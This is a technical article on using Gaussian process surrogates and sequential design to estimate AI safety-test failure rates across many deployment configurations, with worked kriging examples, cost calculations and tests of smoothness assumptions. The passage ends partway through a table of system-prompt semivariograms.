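# Gaussian process surrogates and sequential design for estimating safety evaluation results across deployment configurations

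## Estimating many test results from a few runs

A Gaussian process surrogate is a statistical model that uses the results of completed experiments to predict the results of a larger number that haven't been run, with a margin of error for each prediction. Sequential design means choosing each new experiment based on the earlier ones. Engineers have long combined the two so that they can run fewer slow computer simulations. Evaluators of AI systems can do the same with safety tests, in which they give an AI model a fixed set of test items, have a grader mark each response safe or unsafe, and estimate the failure rate as the share of unsafe responses.

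Evaluators need to estimate many results because a model's failure rate depends on how it is deployed. Companies run the same model inside different scaffolds (programs that split tasks, call tools or combine several model calls), under different system prompts (standing instructions from the operator) and at different temperatures, which control how random the choice of each word is. They also quantize the model, rounding its internal numbers to save memory, and serve it in many languages. Each of these settings is a factor, and each value it can take is a level. A cell is one complete deployment configuration, with one level for each factor. The grid is the set of all cells under study.

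### The price of the full grid

An evaluation that covers 5 models, 4 scaffolds, 4 temperatures, 3 quantizations, 6 system prompts and 5 languages has 7,200 cells, one for each combination. A trial is one item answered once in one cell, so at 300 items per cell the full grid needs 2.16 million trials. When a developer replaces one of the five models with a new version, 1,440 cells go out of date and testers must run another 432,000 trials.

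The cost depends on the items. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 agent rollouts (attempts at tasks that take a model many steps), or roughly 1.84 dollars per attempt. At that price the 7,200-cell grid would cost about 4 million dollars. Short questions with short answers are far cheaper, and some agent tasks are more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the cost of a single benchmark run on that leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude. Eight repeats per cell would raise the cost of the leaderboard from 40,000 dollars to about 320,000, and the cost of the grid to about 32 million.

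Evaluators have so far saved money mainly by cutting items from benchmarks. This works very well for benchmarks of fixed questions, where Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in computation that left the ranking of models nearly intact. For agent benchmarks, the comparable reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold. Even a 3.5-fold reduction would leave more than 600,000 trials on the grid, because cutting items does not reduce the number of cells.

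Results can vary too much between cells to test one and assume that the others resemble it. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) crossed four scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, with five models and gave all 20 combinations the same 328 tasks. Each task contained a planted attack, such as hostile instructions in an uploaded file or a web page. The paper's main measure is the share of trials with unsafe outcomes, excluding inconclusive trials and safe trials with no sign that the agent met the attack or defended against it. This share ranged from 58% in the safest cell to 94% in the least safe.

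*AgentS4D* needed 6,560 trials to cover those 20 cells, which vary only two factors, the model and the harness. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest unsafe share under all four harnesses, so knowing the model helps to predict a cell's result. But the safest harness depended on the model. OpenClaw was safest with three models and Hermes with the other two, so a tester who had tried the harnesses only on GPT-5.5 would have picked the wrong one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is an interaction, meaning that the separate effects of the factors don't fully explain a cell's result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also reports that measured safety changes with the scaffold. A method for estimating untested cells therefore has to use the similarities between cells while allowing for interactions.

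### From ore bodies to computer experiments

Surrogates grew out of a mining problem. Engineers had to decide which panels of rock were worth digging, but knew their metal content only from scattered samples. Around 1950, they usually estimated a panel's content by averaging the samples in it or on its border. Danie Krige noticed that when they dug only the panels with high estimates, the ore was on average poorer than estimated. He corrected for this by giving part of the weight to the panel's own samples and the rest to the average of the whole ore body. Georges Matheron then generalized the idea into a method he named kriging, which gives each sample its own weight. The weights depend on how strongly the ore at two places tends to vary together, and they minimize the variance of the estimation error.

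Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, applied the approach to scientific computer codes. Many of these codes needed a lot of computing, so researchers wanted a predictor of the output that needed less. Sacks and colleagues modelled the output as one realization of a random process, which gave them predictions at inputs nobody had run, estimates of the uncertainty of those predictions, and a statistical basis for choosing which inputs to run. This can avoid a lot of computing, since a single input takes days for some simulations (Sauer, Gramacy and Higdon, 2021, *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates*). Gramacy's *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, traces the word "surrogate" to physics, applied mathematics and engineering, where the fitted model replaced further simulation.

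Like a slow simulator, a safety evaluation takes a lot of time and compute to run, while predicting its result takes almost none. A simulator's inputs are typically numbers, such as an angle or a pressure, and a small change in a number usually makes a small change in the result. Of the six factors in the 7,200-cell grid, only temperature is a number in this sense. Quantization at least has an order, from more bits to fewer, but model, scaffold, system prompt and language are names, with no natural order or distance between them. Unordered inputs need kernels designed for them, and statisticians are still publishing on the subject, as in *Emulators for Large-scale Computer Experiments with Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2026).

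Language models can also respond differently to the same input, unlike the codes Sacks and colleagues wrote about, which always return the same output for the same input. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, changing only the random seed. A grader sorted the responses into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next word, 5 to 12% of prompts (depending on the model) still drew more than one verdict across the five seeds. At temperature 1, 12 to 24% did. Some of this variation comes from the grader, to which Larsen attributes at least 9 of one model's 81 changed verdicts at temperature 0. Whatever the source, a tester who runs the same cell twice can get two different failure rates.

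Surrogates can be used even when results are noisy. *Historical Perspective* describes how surrogate methods spread to simulations of epidemics and inventories, which are also random. But Gramacy's *Gaussian Process Regression*, a later chapter of the same textbook, praises Gaussian process surrogates most highly when outputs vary fairly smoothly with inputs and the signal is strong relative to the noise. Whether safety results meet either condition is an empirical question.

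AI evaluators have only recently begun to use Gaussian processes. *ProEval* (2026) fits one over test items to estimate a model's average score and find its failures from a small sample of questions. Predicting across configurations means fitting the process over cells instead of items. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model of their results and disclose its assumptions. The agency demonstrates one such technique on 22 language models and observes that AI evaluators seldom use it, although it is standard in other fields.

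### Gaussian process, kernel and posterior

A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, whereas a normal distribution extends over the whole number line. To get round the mismatch, one works with the logit of the failure rate, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A failure rate of 50% has a logit of 0, a rate of 12% has a logit of about −2, and a rate of 5% has a logit of about −3. The rate for a logit $z$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

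The function $f(x)$ denotes the logit of the true failure rate in cell $x$. Before testing, $f$ is unknown everywhere. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over the functions that $f$ might be, in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. On the grid, $f$ is a list of 7,200 numbers, and the GP is a joint normal distribution over that list.

A joint normal distribution needs a mean for each entry and a covariance for each pair of entries. For the mean one can use a constant $m$, the best guess about a cell before any testing. The covariances come from the kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ of two cells. When the two cells are the same, $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance, which measures how far the cell's logit might lie from $m$. When they differ, $k(x,x')$ measures how strongly their results go together. A common kernel for numerical inputs is

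$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the inputs, $\tau^2$ is the prior variance and $\theta$ sets how quickly the correlation fades. With $\theta = 1$, points at distance 1 have a correlation of 0.37, and points at distance 4 have practically none. Not every function can serve as a kernel. The covariances it yields have to be consistent with one another, so that no weighted sum of cells ends up with a negative variance.

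The kernel contains nearly all of the analyst's assumptions about how results in different cells are related. If it sets every correlation between different cells to zero, each run gives information only about its own cell, and the full grid needs 7,200 runs. If it sets them all close to one, a few runs would be enough.

Now suppose testers have made $n$ runs, a run being a batch of trials in one cell, and have converted each observed failure rate to a logit $y_i$. Each $y_i$ equals the true value $f(x_i)$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The rule for conditioning one part of a joint normal distribution on another then gives the posterior, the distribution of $f(x)$ for any cell once the data are in. It is again normal. Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, write it with the noise term explicit, and with a constant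 prior mean added it reads

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})$$

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mu(x)$ is the posterior mean, the estimate for cell $x$, and $s^2(x)$ is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains about it.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of observed logits and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, so $\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1}$ lists how far each result fell from the prior guess.
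- $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the column of covariances between cell $x$ and each cell with a run.
- $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of covariances among the cells with runs. $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\sigma^2 I$ adds the noise variance to each run's own entry.
- The superscript $\top$ turns a column into a row, and $-1$ denotes the matrix inverse.

In the formula for the mean, $\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ is a row of weights, one per run. The estimate is the prior mean plus the weighted sum of the runs' deviations from it. A run gets more weight when its cell correlates strongly with $x$ and less when its result is noisy. If two tested cells are near duplicates, the inverse splits the weight between them, so the same information is not counted twice. This generalizes Krige's compromise, with the prior mean replacing the ore body's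 average.

The variance formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part that the runs account for, without using the observed results $\mathbf{y}$. With the kernel and the noise variance held fixed, two runs therefore leave the same uncertainty about a third cell whether their results agree or contradict each other. This lets a tester calculate how much a run would reduce the uncertainty before doing it. It also means that the width of an interval comes from the kernel, not from evidence in the results that the grid is well behaved.

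The data do influence the width indirectly, because analysts usually estimate the kernel's parameters and the noise variance from the same runs. Sauer and colleagues describe choosing the values that make the observed results most probable, or averaging over all plausible values, which they consider potentially crucial when runs are few. Riis and colleagues illustrate why by fitting two GPs to one small data set, one with high noise and a slowly varying function, the other with low noise and a rapidly varying function. Both fits look reasonable, but they lead to different choices of the next run.

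### Fit, choose, run, refit

Sequential design uses these formulas to choose each new run. The evaluator starts with a small set of runs and fits the GP to them. An acquisition rule, a formula that rates how useful a run would be, then scores every candidate cell, for example by how uncertain the cell still is. The evaluator runs the highest-scoring cell, adds the result to the data and fits the GP again. This repeats until the money runs out or the intervals are narrow enough for the decision.

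Fitting the GP takes little time compared with running the tests. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, but for a few hundred runs this is a fraction of a second on a laptop. A more serious weakness, which Riis and colleagues point out, is that the same GP is used both to make the predictions and to choose the next runs. A poor early fit therefore leads to unhelpful runs, which do little to correct it.

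### A grid of four cells

An example with two factors, each with two levels, is small enough to work through by hand. The four cells are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is 1 if the model has a scaffold and the second is 1 if the model is quantized. Testers have run 00 and 11 and want an estimate for 01, the quantized model without a scaffold.

We assume a prior mean of −2 on the logit scale, which is a failure rate of about 12%, and a prior variance of 1. Before any run, the 95% interval for a cell is therefore 2% to 49%. We also assume that each factor in which two cells differ multiplies their correlation by 0.6, so the correlation is 0.6 for cells that differ in one factor and 0.36 for cells that differ in both. We set the noise variance to 0.1, which corresponds to about 95 trials at a 12% failure rate, because the logit of an observed failure rate has a variance of roughly $1/(np(1-p))$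 for $n$ trials at a true rate $p$.

The run in 00 gives a logit of −3 (about 5% failures) and the run in 11 gives −0.5 (about 38%). Their deviations from the prior mean are −1 and +1.5. Cell 01 differs from each tested cell in one factor, and the tested cells differ from each other in two, so

$$\mathbf{k}(01) = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K+\sigma^2 I = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.36\\ 0.36 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

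By symmetry both runs receive the same weight, $0.6/(1.1+0.36) = 0.411$. The posterior mean and variance are then

$$\mu(01) = -2 + 0.411\,(-1) + 0.411\,(1.5) = -1.79$$

$$s^2(01) = 1 - 0.411 \times 0.6 - 0.411 \times 0.6 = 0.507$$

A logit of −1.79 is a failure rate of about 14%. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.507} = 0.71$, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard deviations either way) runs from −3.19 to −0.40 in logits, or a failure rate of about 4% to 40%. This interval is for the true failure rate in cell 01, and the result of a future run there would vary more because it would have its own noise.

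This is a modest gain over the prior's 2% to 49%. A direct run of 95 trials with a 14% failure rate would give an interval of roughly 9% to 23%. The fit also gives cells 10 and 01 the same estimate, because both differ from each tested cell in one factor. Failures rose sharply between 00 and 11, but these two runs cannot show whether the scaffold or the quantization was responsible.

In a larger grid, more cells can inform each estimate. Every cell in the 7,200-cell grid has 21 neighbours that differ from it in a single factor. If testers ran all 21, and the correlation was still 0.6 for each factor, the posterior variance of the untested cell would fall from 0.507 to about 0.15. Each of those runs would also improve the estimates for other cells.

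The constant noise variance is a simplification. With 95 trials, the approximation above gives a variance of about 0.23 at the 5% failure rate of cell 00, where four or five failures occur, and about 0.04 at the 38% rate of cell 11. Using these values gives cell 11 more weight and raises the estimate for cell 01 from 14% to 16%, with an interval of 4% to 43%. The simplification causes little error here, but it causes more when failures are so rare that a run may contain none, because an observed rate of zero has no finite logit.

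The assumed correlation of 0.6 matters more. The table repeats the calculation with different values for the correlation per differing factor, keeping the same two results and the original noise variance.

| Correlation per differing factor | Weight on each run | Posterior variance | Estimate for 01 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs, prior only | none | 1.000 | 12% | 2% to 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.930 | 13% | 2% to 49% |
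| 0.6 | 0.411 | 0.507 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.152 | 15% | 7% to 27% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the two runs add almost no information about cell 01, while at 0.9 they add nearly as much as a direct run would. The estimate barely changes from row to row, so a tester who looked only at the estimates would miss this difference. If the true correlation is 0.2 but the analyst has assumed 0.9, the reported interval of 7% to 27% is far too narrow, and two runs are too few to reveal the mistake.

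## Laying out the configuration grid and choosing what to estimate

In the four-cell example, each factor had two levels, so two cells either agreed on a factor or differed, and one correlation was enough to describe the difference. With three or more levels, the analyst also has to decide which levels are close to each other. How much the analyst can say about closeness depends on the kind of setting.

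### Four kinds of factor

Temperature is a number, and the distance between two values, such as 0.3 and 0.7, is meaningful, so the kernel for numerical inputs applies directly. One parameter sets how quickly the correlation between results fades as temperatures get further apart. The surrogate can also predict results at a temperature that nobody has run, such as 0.5.

Quantization is an ordered factor. A model may run at 16, 8 or 4 bits, but equal spacing would be a poor assumption because the step from 8 to 4 could change its behavior far more than the step from 16 to 8. *A General Framework For Modeling Gaussian Process with Qualitative and Quantitative Factors* (Deng and Wu, 2026) places the levels of such a factor on a line in order and estimates the gaps between them from the data, so three levels require estimating two gaps.

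Model, scaffold and language are unordered, so the usual correlation functions don't work on them directly, as *A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling* (2018) points out. The most flexible remedy gives each pair of levels its own correlation, or 10 for five models, 6 for four scaffolds and 10 for five languages. All 26 have to be estimated from the runs, which give no information about a sixth model until someone tests it. The simplest remedy uses one correlation per factor, as the four-cell example did.

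A system prompt is free text. The analyst can treat six prompts as unordered labels, which adds 15 more pairs, or use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *ProEval* does the latter with test items. Applied to system prompts, it would let the surrogate predict the failure rate for an untested prompt, provided that similar prompts have similar failure rates.

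That proviso may hold for some models and fail for others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse biology research questions, and repeated 36 of the questions under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied across the prompts by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A distance between the prompts' texts cannot represent this difference between models on its own.

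### Cells that cannot exist

Crossing all the levels produces some combinations that nobody can deploy. Users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5.2, one of the six models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. If one of the five models in the 7,200-cell grid has this restriction, its 1,440 cells drop to 360 and the grid shrinks to 6,120. If its developer also serves it at only one precision, its cells drop to 120 and the grid shrinks to 5,880.

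Impossible cells waste money if they stay in the grid. No direct run can reduce their uncertainty, so an acquisition rule that favors uncertain cells may keep selecting them. If the provider silently ignores the temperature setting, testers pay for runs at four temperatures that all test the same configuration, and the fit makes temperature appear to have no effect.

Some combinations run but don't produce the configuration named in their label. When *Safety Under Scaffolding* tried an additional scaffold with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's restrictive system prompt suppressed the scaffold's functions in all ten cases. A few pilot trials in each doubtful combination would catch this.

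### Benchmark, answer format and judge

Unlike the factors so far, the benchmark, the answer format and the judge (the model or rule that marks responses) are part of the measurement rather than the deployment, but they also change the result. In the scaffold study, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the scoring method that goes with each, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. If these vary between cells and nobody records it, the analyst will attribute the resulting difference to the model or the scaffold.

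Evaluators can hold the benchmark, answer format and judge fixed, in which case the estimates apply only to that combination, or they can make one of them an explicit factor. Using two answer formats would double the grid to 14,400 cells and require new responses in each format. Adding a second judge would take much less work, because it can score the responses already saved.

Keeping the judge fixed can be awkward. Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models and didn't let any company's model judge that company's own systems. Their three-judge panel included an NVIDIA model, so when they added another NVIDIA model, a different panel of two scored it. Any gap between that model and the rest may partly reflect the change of panel.

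### Four targets

Let $p(x)$ be the failure rate in cell $x$, so that its logit is $f(x)$, and let $G$ be the grid, with $|G|$ cells. A developer who wants to publish a table in which customers can look up their own configuration needs $p(x)$ for every $x$ in $G$. A natural measure of accuracy for this target is the posterior variance averaged over the grid,

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}s^2(x)$$

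which is the discrete form of the integral that Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, minimize when they choose simulation runs.

For a decision about the total amount of harm, the relevant target is the average weighted by expected use:

$$\bar p=\sum_{x\in G}w(x)\,p(x),\qquad \sum_{x\in G}w(x)=1$$

Here $w(x)$ is the share of use that falls in cell $x$. Reliability engineers call these weights an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates one from a log of past use and treats the estimate as uncertain. The weights can matter as much as the rates. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see about 87% correct answers, and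 a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

A developer deciding which configurations to block needs the set of cells above a limit $\lambda$:

$$A_\lambda=\{x\in G : p(x)>\lambda\}$$

Because the rates are uncertain, *ProEval* uses a cautious version of this set, which on the logit scale contains every cell with $\mu(x)+\beta s(x)\ge\operatorname{logit}(\lambda)$. A larger $\beta$ can include more cells. In the four-cell example, the estimate of 14% for cell 01 is below a limit of 20%, but the cell's posterior probability of exceeding that limit is about 28%. Setting $\beta=1$ is enough to include it.

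The last target is the worst cell,

$$p_{\max}=\max_{x\in G}p(x)$$

which matters when users can pick any configuration, or when an attacker can look for the weakest one.

One fitted surrogate can be used to estimate all four targets. The analyst draws many random versions of the whole grid from the posterior, converts the logits to failure rates, and computes each target in every draw. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, do much the same with test prompts, deriving the mean, the number above a threshold and the minimum from one set of per-prompt rates. The draws are essential for the worst cell, because the highest estimate tends to be lower than the highest true rate when any of several uncertain cells may turn out worse than its estimate. The highest raw result tends to be too high, because it is partly bad luck. Krige's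 richest-looking panels turned out poorer than estimated for a similar reason.

### A good average with a dangerous cell

An estimate that is accurate for one target can be badly wrong for another. In this invented grid, the surrogate has estimated the last cell from its neighbours, which are all fairly safe.

| Scaffold | Precision | Share of use | True failure rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
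| None | Full | 60% | 2% | 2.1% |
| None | 4-bit | 20% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Tool agent | Full | 12% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Tool agent | 4-bit | 5% | 6% | 5.8% |
| Map-reduce | Full | 2.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Map-reduce | 4-bit | 0.5% | 40% | 8% |

The true weighted average is 2.9% and the estimated one is 2.8%. With a limit of 10%, however, the estimates show no cell above it, and they put the worst cell at 8% when its true rate is 40%. At ten million responses a month, that cell produces 20,000 unsafe responses rather than the estimated 4,000. This error barely changes the average because the cell gets so little use.

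An evaluator who needs only the average may not need a surrogate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) has more than 8,000 configurations for each test scenario and makes 20 attempts per scenario, using randomly drawn configurations. It warns that repeating attempts in a single configuration gives a narrow interval around the wrong quantity. But when configurations are drawn at random in proportion to use, few trials fall in rare cells. Of 3,000 such trials on the invented grid, about 15 would fall in the dangerous cell, and in a grid of 7,200 cells, most cells would get no trials.

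### More cells or more trials per cell

A run has a fixed charge $c_0$ for setting up the cell, such as loading a model or building a scaffold, and a charge $c_1$ for each trial. A budget $T$ spread over $C$ cells with $n$ trials each therefore satisfies

$$T=C\,(c_0+c_1 n)$$

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses the same form for tests of automated research, with one charge per implementation and another per random seed. Medical trials that recruit whole clinics face this trade-off as well. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number per cluster that makes the estimated effect as precise as the budget allows, which in the present notation is

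$$n=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of single trials within a cell and $\sigma_b$ that of the true failure rates between cells.

Suppose the failure rate averages about 10%, which makes $\sigma_w$ about 0.3, and $\sigma_b$ is 0.1. The budget is 5,000 dollars and each trial costs 10 cents. The table gives the best allocation for estimating the unweighted average over the grid and compares its standard error with that of a fixed 300 trials per cell.

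| Fixed charge per cell | Best trials per cell | Cells | Standard error | Standard error with 300 trials per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.28 points | 0.80 points |
| $10 | 30 | 384 | 0.58 points | 0.91 points |
| $100 | 95 | 45 | 1.56 points | 1.65 points |

Many small runs are much better than a few large ones when each run needs little setup, but the choice hardly matters when setup is extensive. This calculation is only a starting point because it assumes randomly chosen cells and ignores the correlations that a surrogate uses. It also applies only to estimating the average. Testers need about 700 trials in a single cell to distinguish a true failure rate of 8% from a limit of 10%. Very small runs are also hard to convert to logits because many contain no failures. At a failure rate of 10%, this happens in about 35% of ten-trial runs.

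In sequential design, testers may incur the fixed charge each time they return to a cell. Binois and Larson (2025), in *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions*, point out that two requests for one trial each incur a total charge of $2(c_0+c_1)$, while one request for two trials incurs $c_0+2c_1$. Their motivating case is quantum computing, where the charge for preparing a circuit is roughly 100 to 1,000 times the charge for one measurement. In AI evaluation, cells can often share the fixed charge. Loading one model at one precision covers 480 of the grid's 7,200 cells, so grouping runs by model and precision reduces the total charge.

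### The same items in every cell

Testers also have to decide whether every cell gets the same items. If cells $A$ and $B$ each answer $n$ items, with single-trial variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the variance of the difference between their observed failure rates is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is zero when the items are different and usually positive when they are the same, since an item that is hard for one configuration tends to be hard for others. With 300 items, variances of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.5, sharing the items cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.4 to 1.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction and recommends it wherever practicable. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the analysis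 to any number of models with a random term for each question's difficulty.

Sharing items also changes how much repeated answers help. For one model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to the items, so adding new items improves the estimate more than repeating answers does. When a comparison uses shared items, much of that variance cancels and the randomness of the answers remains. For a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable on different questions and by 8 on the same questions. If testers also average several answers per question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

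The drawback of sharing items is that the cells' errors become correlated. If the 300 items are unusually hard, every cell looks worse than it is, and testing more cells does not correct this. Under the same assumptions, the average over 100 cells has a standard error of 1.2 points with shared items and 0.17 points with fresh items in each cell. Simulation researchers met the same problem when they reused random numbers across inputs. *The effects of common random numbers on stochastic kriging metamodels* (2012) confirms that this reuse makes a surrogate's predictions worse but its slope estimates better.

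The analyst can at least report the uncertainty correctly. In *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models*, Zou and Zhang (2018) write the posterior with a full error covariance matrix in place of the $\sigma^2 I$ in the earlier formulas. The covariances due to shared items go in its off-diagonal entries. If half the noise variance in the four-cell example were shared, the posterior variance of cell 01 would rise from 0.507 to 0.523. The increase is small because most of the uncertainty about cell 01 comes from not having run it. The increase grows as testers cover more of the grid, and omitting the covariances generally makes intervals for failure rates too narrow.

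None of this applies if the target is the failure rate on exactly these 300 items, as with a fixed acceptance test, because their difficulty is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. When language is a factor, translations of the same question also count as shared items. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when accounting for this, compared with 0.86 when treating the translations as independent.

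### What to write down before the first run

*Safety Under Scaffolding* registered its hypotheses and main analysis publicly before collecting data and listed 29 analytic choices that could affect the findings. It still had to replace one set of items that turned out not to test a safety property, but readers can see the change because the original plan is on record. A plan for a configuration grid should state:

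- each factor, its type and its levels, with exact model versions and the full text of every system prompt;
- the combinations removed as impossible, and those merged because a setting has no effect;
- the benchmark, answer format and judge, and whether each is fixed or a factor;
- the target, with the limit $\lambda$ or the usage weights and where they come from;
- the budget, the fixed and per-trial charges, the trials per run and the rule for stopping;
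- which items each cell receives, and whether the target is the failure rate on those items or on all items like them;
- the cells set aside for checking the surrogate's predictions;
- the treatment of empty responses, unreadable answers and judge failures, and of responses from the wrong model, which led the scaffold study to discard 2,000 records.

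## Do safety results vary smoothly across configurations?

A surrogate can estimate the result for an untested cell only if results from other cells carry information about it. Analysts often call this condition smoothness, but the word covers three assumptions, and a grid can satisfy one while violating another.

### Similar neighbours, stationarity and small interactions

One assumption is that nearby cells have similar results. For temperature, nearby means close in value. For unordered settings, it means differing in few factors, so the assumption is that changing a single setting usually changes the failure rate only a little.

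Stationarity means that the correlation between two cells depends only on the distance between them, as it does in the kernel for numerical inputs. For unordered settings, it means that swapping one scaffold for another weakens the correlation equally for every pair of scaffolds and every model. The biology refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues measured violate this condition, because changing the system prompt barely affected the Anthropic models' rates but affected the other models' rates much more.

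The assumption that high-order interactions are small concerns how effects combine. In a two-way interaction, the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. In a three-way interaction, that dependence also changes with a third factor, for example the language. Without interactions among three or more factors, 203 numbers (one average, 21 main effects and 181 pairwise adjustments) would determine all 7,200 logits in the grid. The assumption doesn't require a factor's values to have an order or a distance between them, so it makes sense for categorical factors as well as numeric ones.

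Neighbouring configurations can have very different results even when interactions are small. Suppose a scaffold raises the logit of one model's failure rate from −3 to −1, and a second model's logit is −2.5 without the scaffold. If the effects add, the second model's logit with the scaffold is −0.5. The scaffold then raises the failure rate from 5% to 27% for the first model and from 8% to 38% for the second, yet three of these rates are enough to calculate the fourth exactly.

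A kernel can tie these assumptions together without the analyst noticing. If each factor in which two cells differ multiplies their correlation by $\rho$, as in the four-cell example, then interactions among exactly $j$ of six factors receive this share of the prior variance:

$$\binom{6}{j}\,\rho^{\,6-j}\,(1-\rho)^{j}$$

The surrogate assigns 46% of the variance to interactions among three or more factors at $\rho=0.6$, and 1.6% at $\rho=0.9$. An analyst who lowers $\rho$ because neighbouring configurations appear to give different results therefore also assigns more variance to these high-order interactions, which may not exist.

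There is little evidence on how large these interactions are. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* formally assumes that effects are additive except for two-way interactions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's own effect, while the three-way interaction that also includes the model added only about 0.8 points of explained variance.

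### The semivariogram

Geostatisticians measure how quickly results drift apart with a semivariogram. It takes all pairs of results that lie about a distance $d$ apart, a set $P_d$ with $|P_d|$ pairs, and computes half their mean squared difference:

$$\gamma(d)=\frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(y_i-y_j)^2$$

If the results are stationary, with prior variance $\tau^2$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $k(d)$ at distance $d$, then $\gamma(d)$ estimates $\sigma^2+\tau^2-k(d)$. The curve starts low if near neighbours are alike and levels off once distance stops mattering. Analysts often fit an exponential curve to it:

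$$\gamma(d)=c_0+c_1\left(1-e^{-d/a}\right)$$

The nugget $c_0$ is the difference that remains between results at nearly the same place, due to noise or to variation too fine to detect. The curve flattens at $c_0+c_1$, called the sill, and $a$ is the range. Apart from the nugget, the correlation at distance $d$ is $e^{-d/a}$, which is 0.37 at $d=a$ and 0.05 at $d=3a$.

With unordered settings, the analyst can group pairs by which factors differ. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, published results that are convenient for this. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in five wordings: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English-Chinese mixture and an indirect question. Converting their 25 unsafe-response rates to logits gives these values:

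| Pairs of cells that differ in | Number of pairs | Half the mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 50 | 0.12 |
| Model only | 50 | 0.27 |
| Both | 200 | 0.28 |

With a sill of 0.28, results for two wordings on the same model have a correlation of a little under 0.6, and results for two models on the same wording are almost uncorrelated. Testing a model on one wording would therefore help considerably in predicting its results on other wordings, but would help little in predicting another model's results.

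These averages also hide non-stationarity across models. For wording alone, the value is 0.03 within Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.27 within DeepSeek-V3. Most of DeepSeek's variation comes from the indirect questions, which cut its unsafe rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. Part of that drop may be artificial, because the judge rated only 82% of the indirect questions as preserving the harmful intent.

### System prompts

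Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, computed semivariograms for system prompts. While comparing methods that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise a model's accuracy, they collected every prompt that ranked among the best at some stage. They defined the distance between two prompts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
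|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Agent tasks in apps | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Tagging financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

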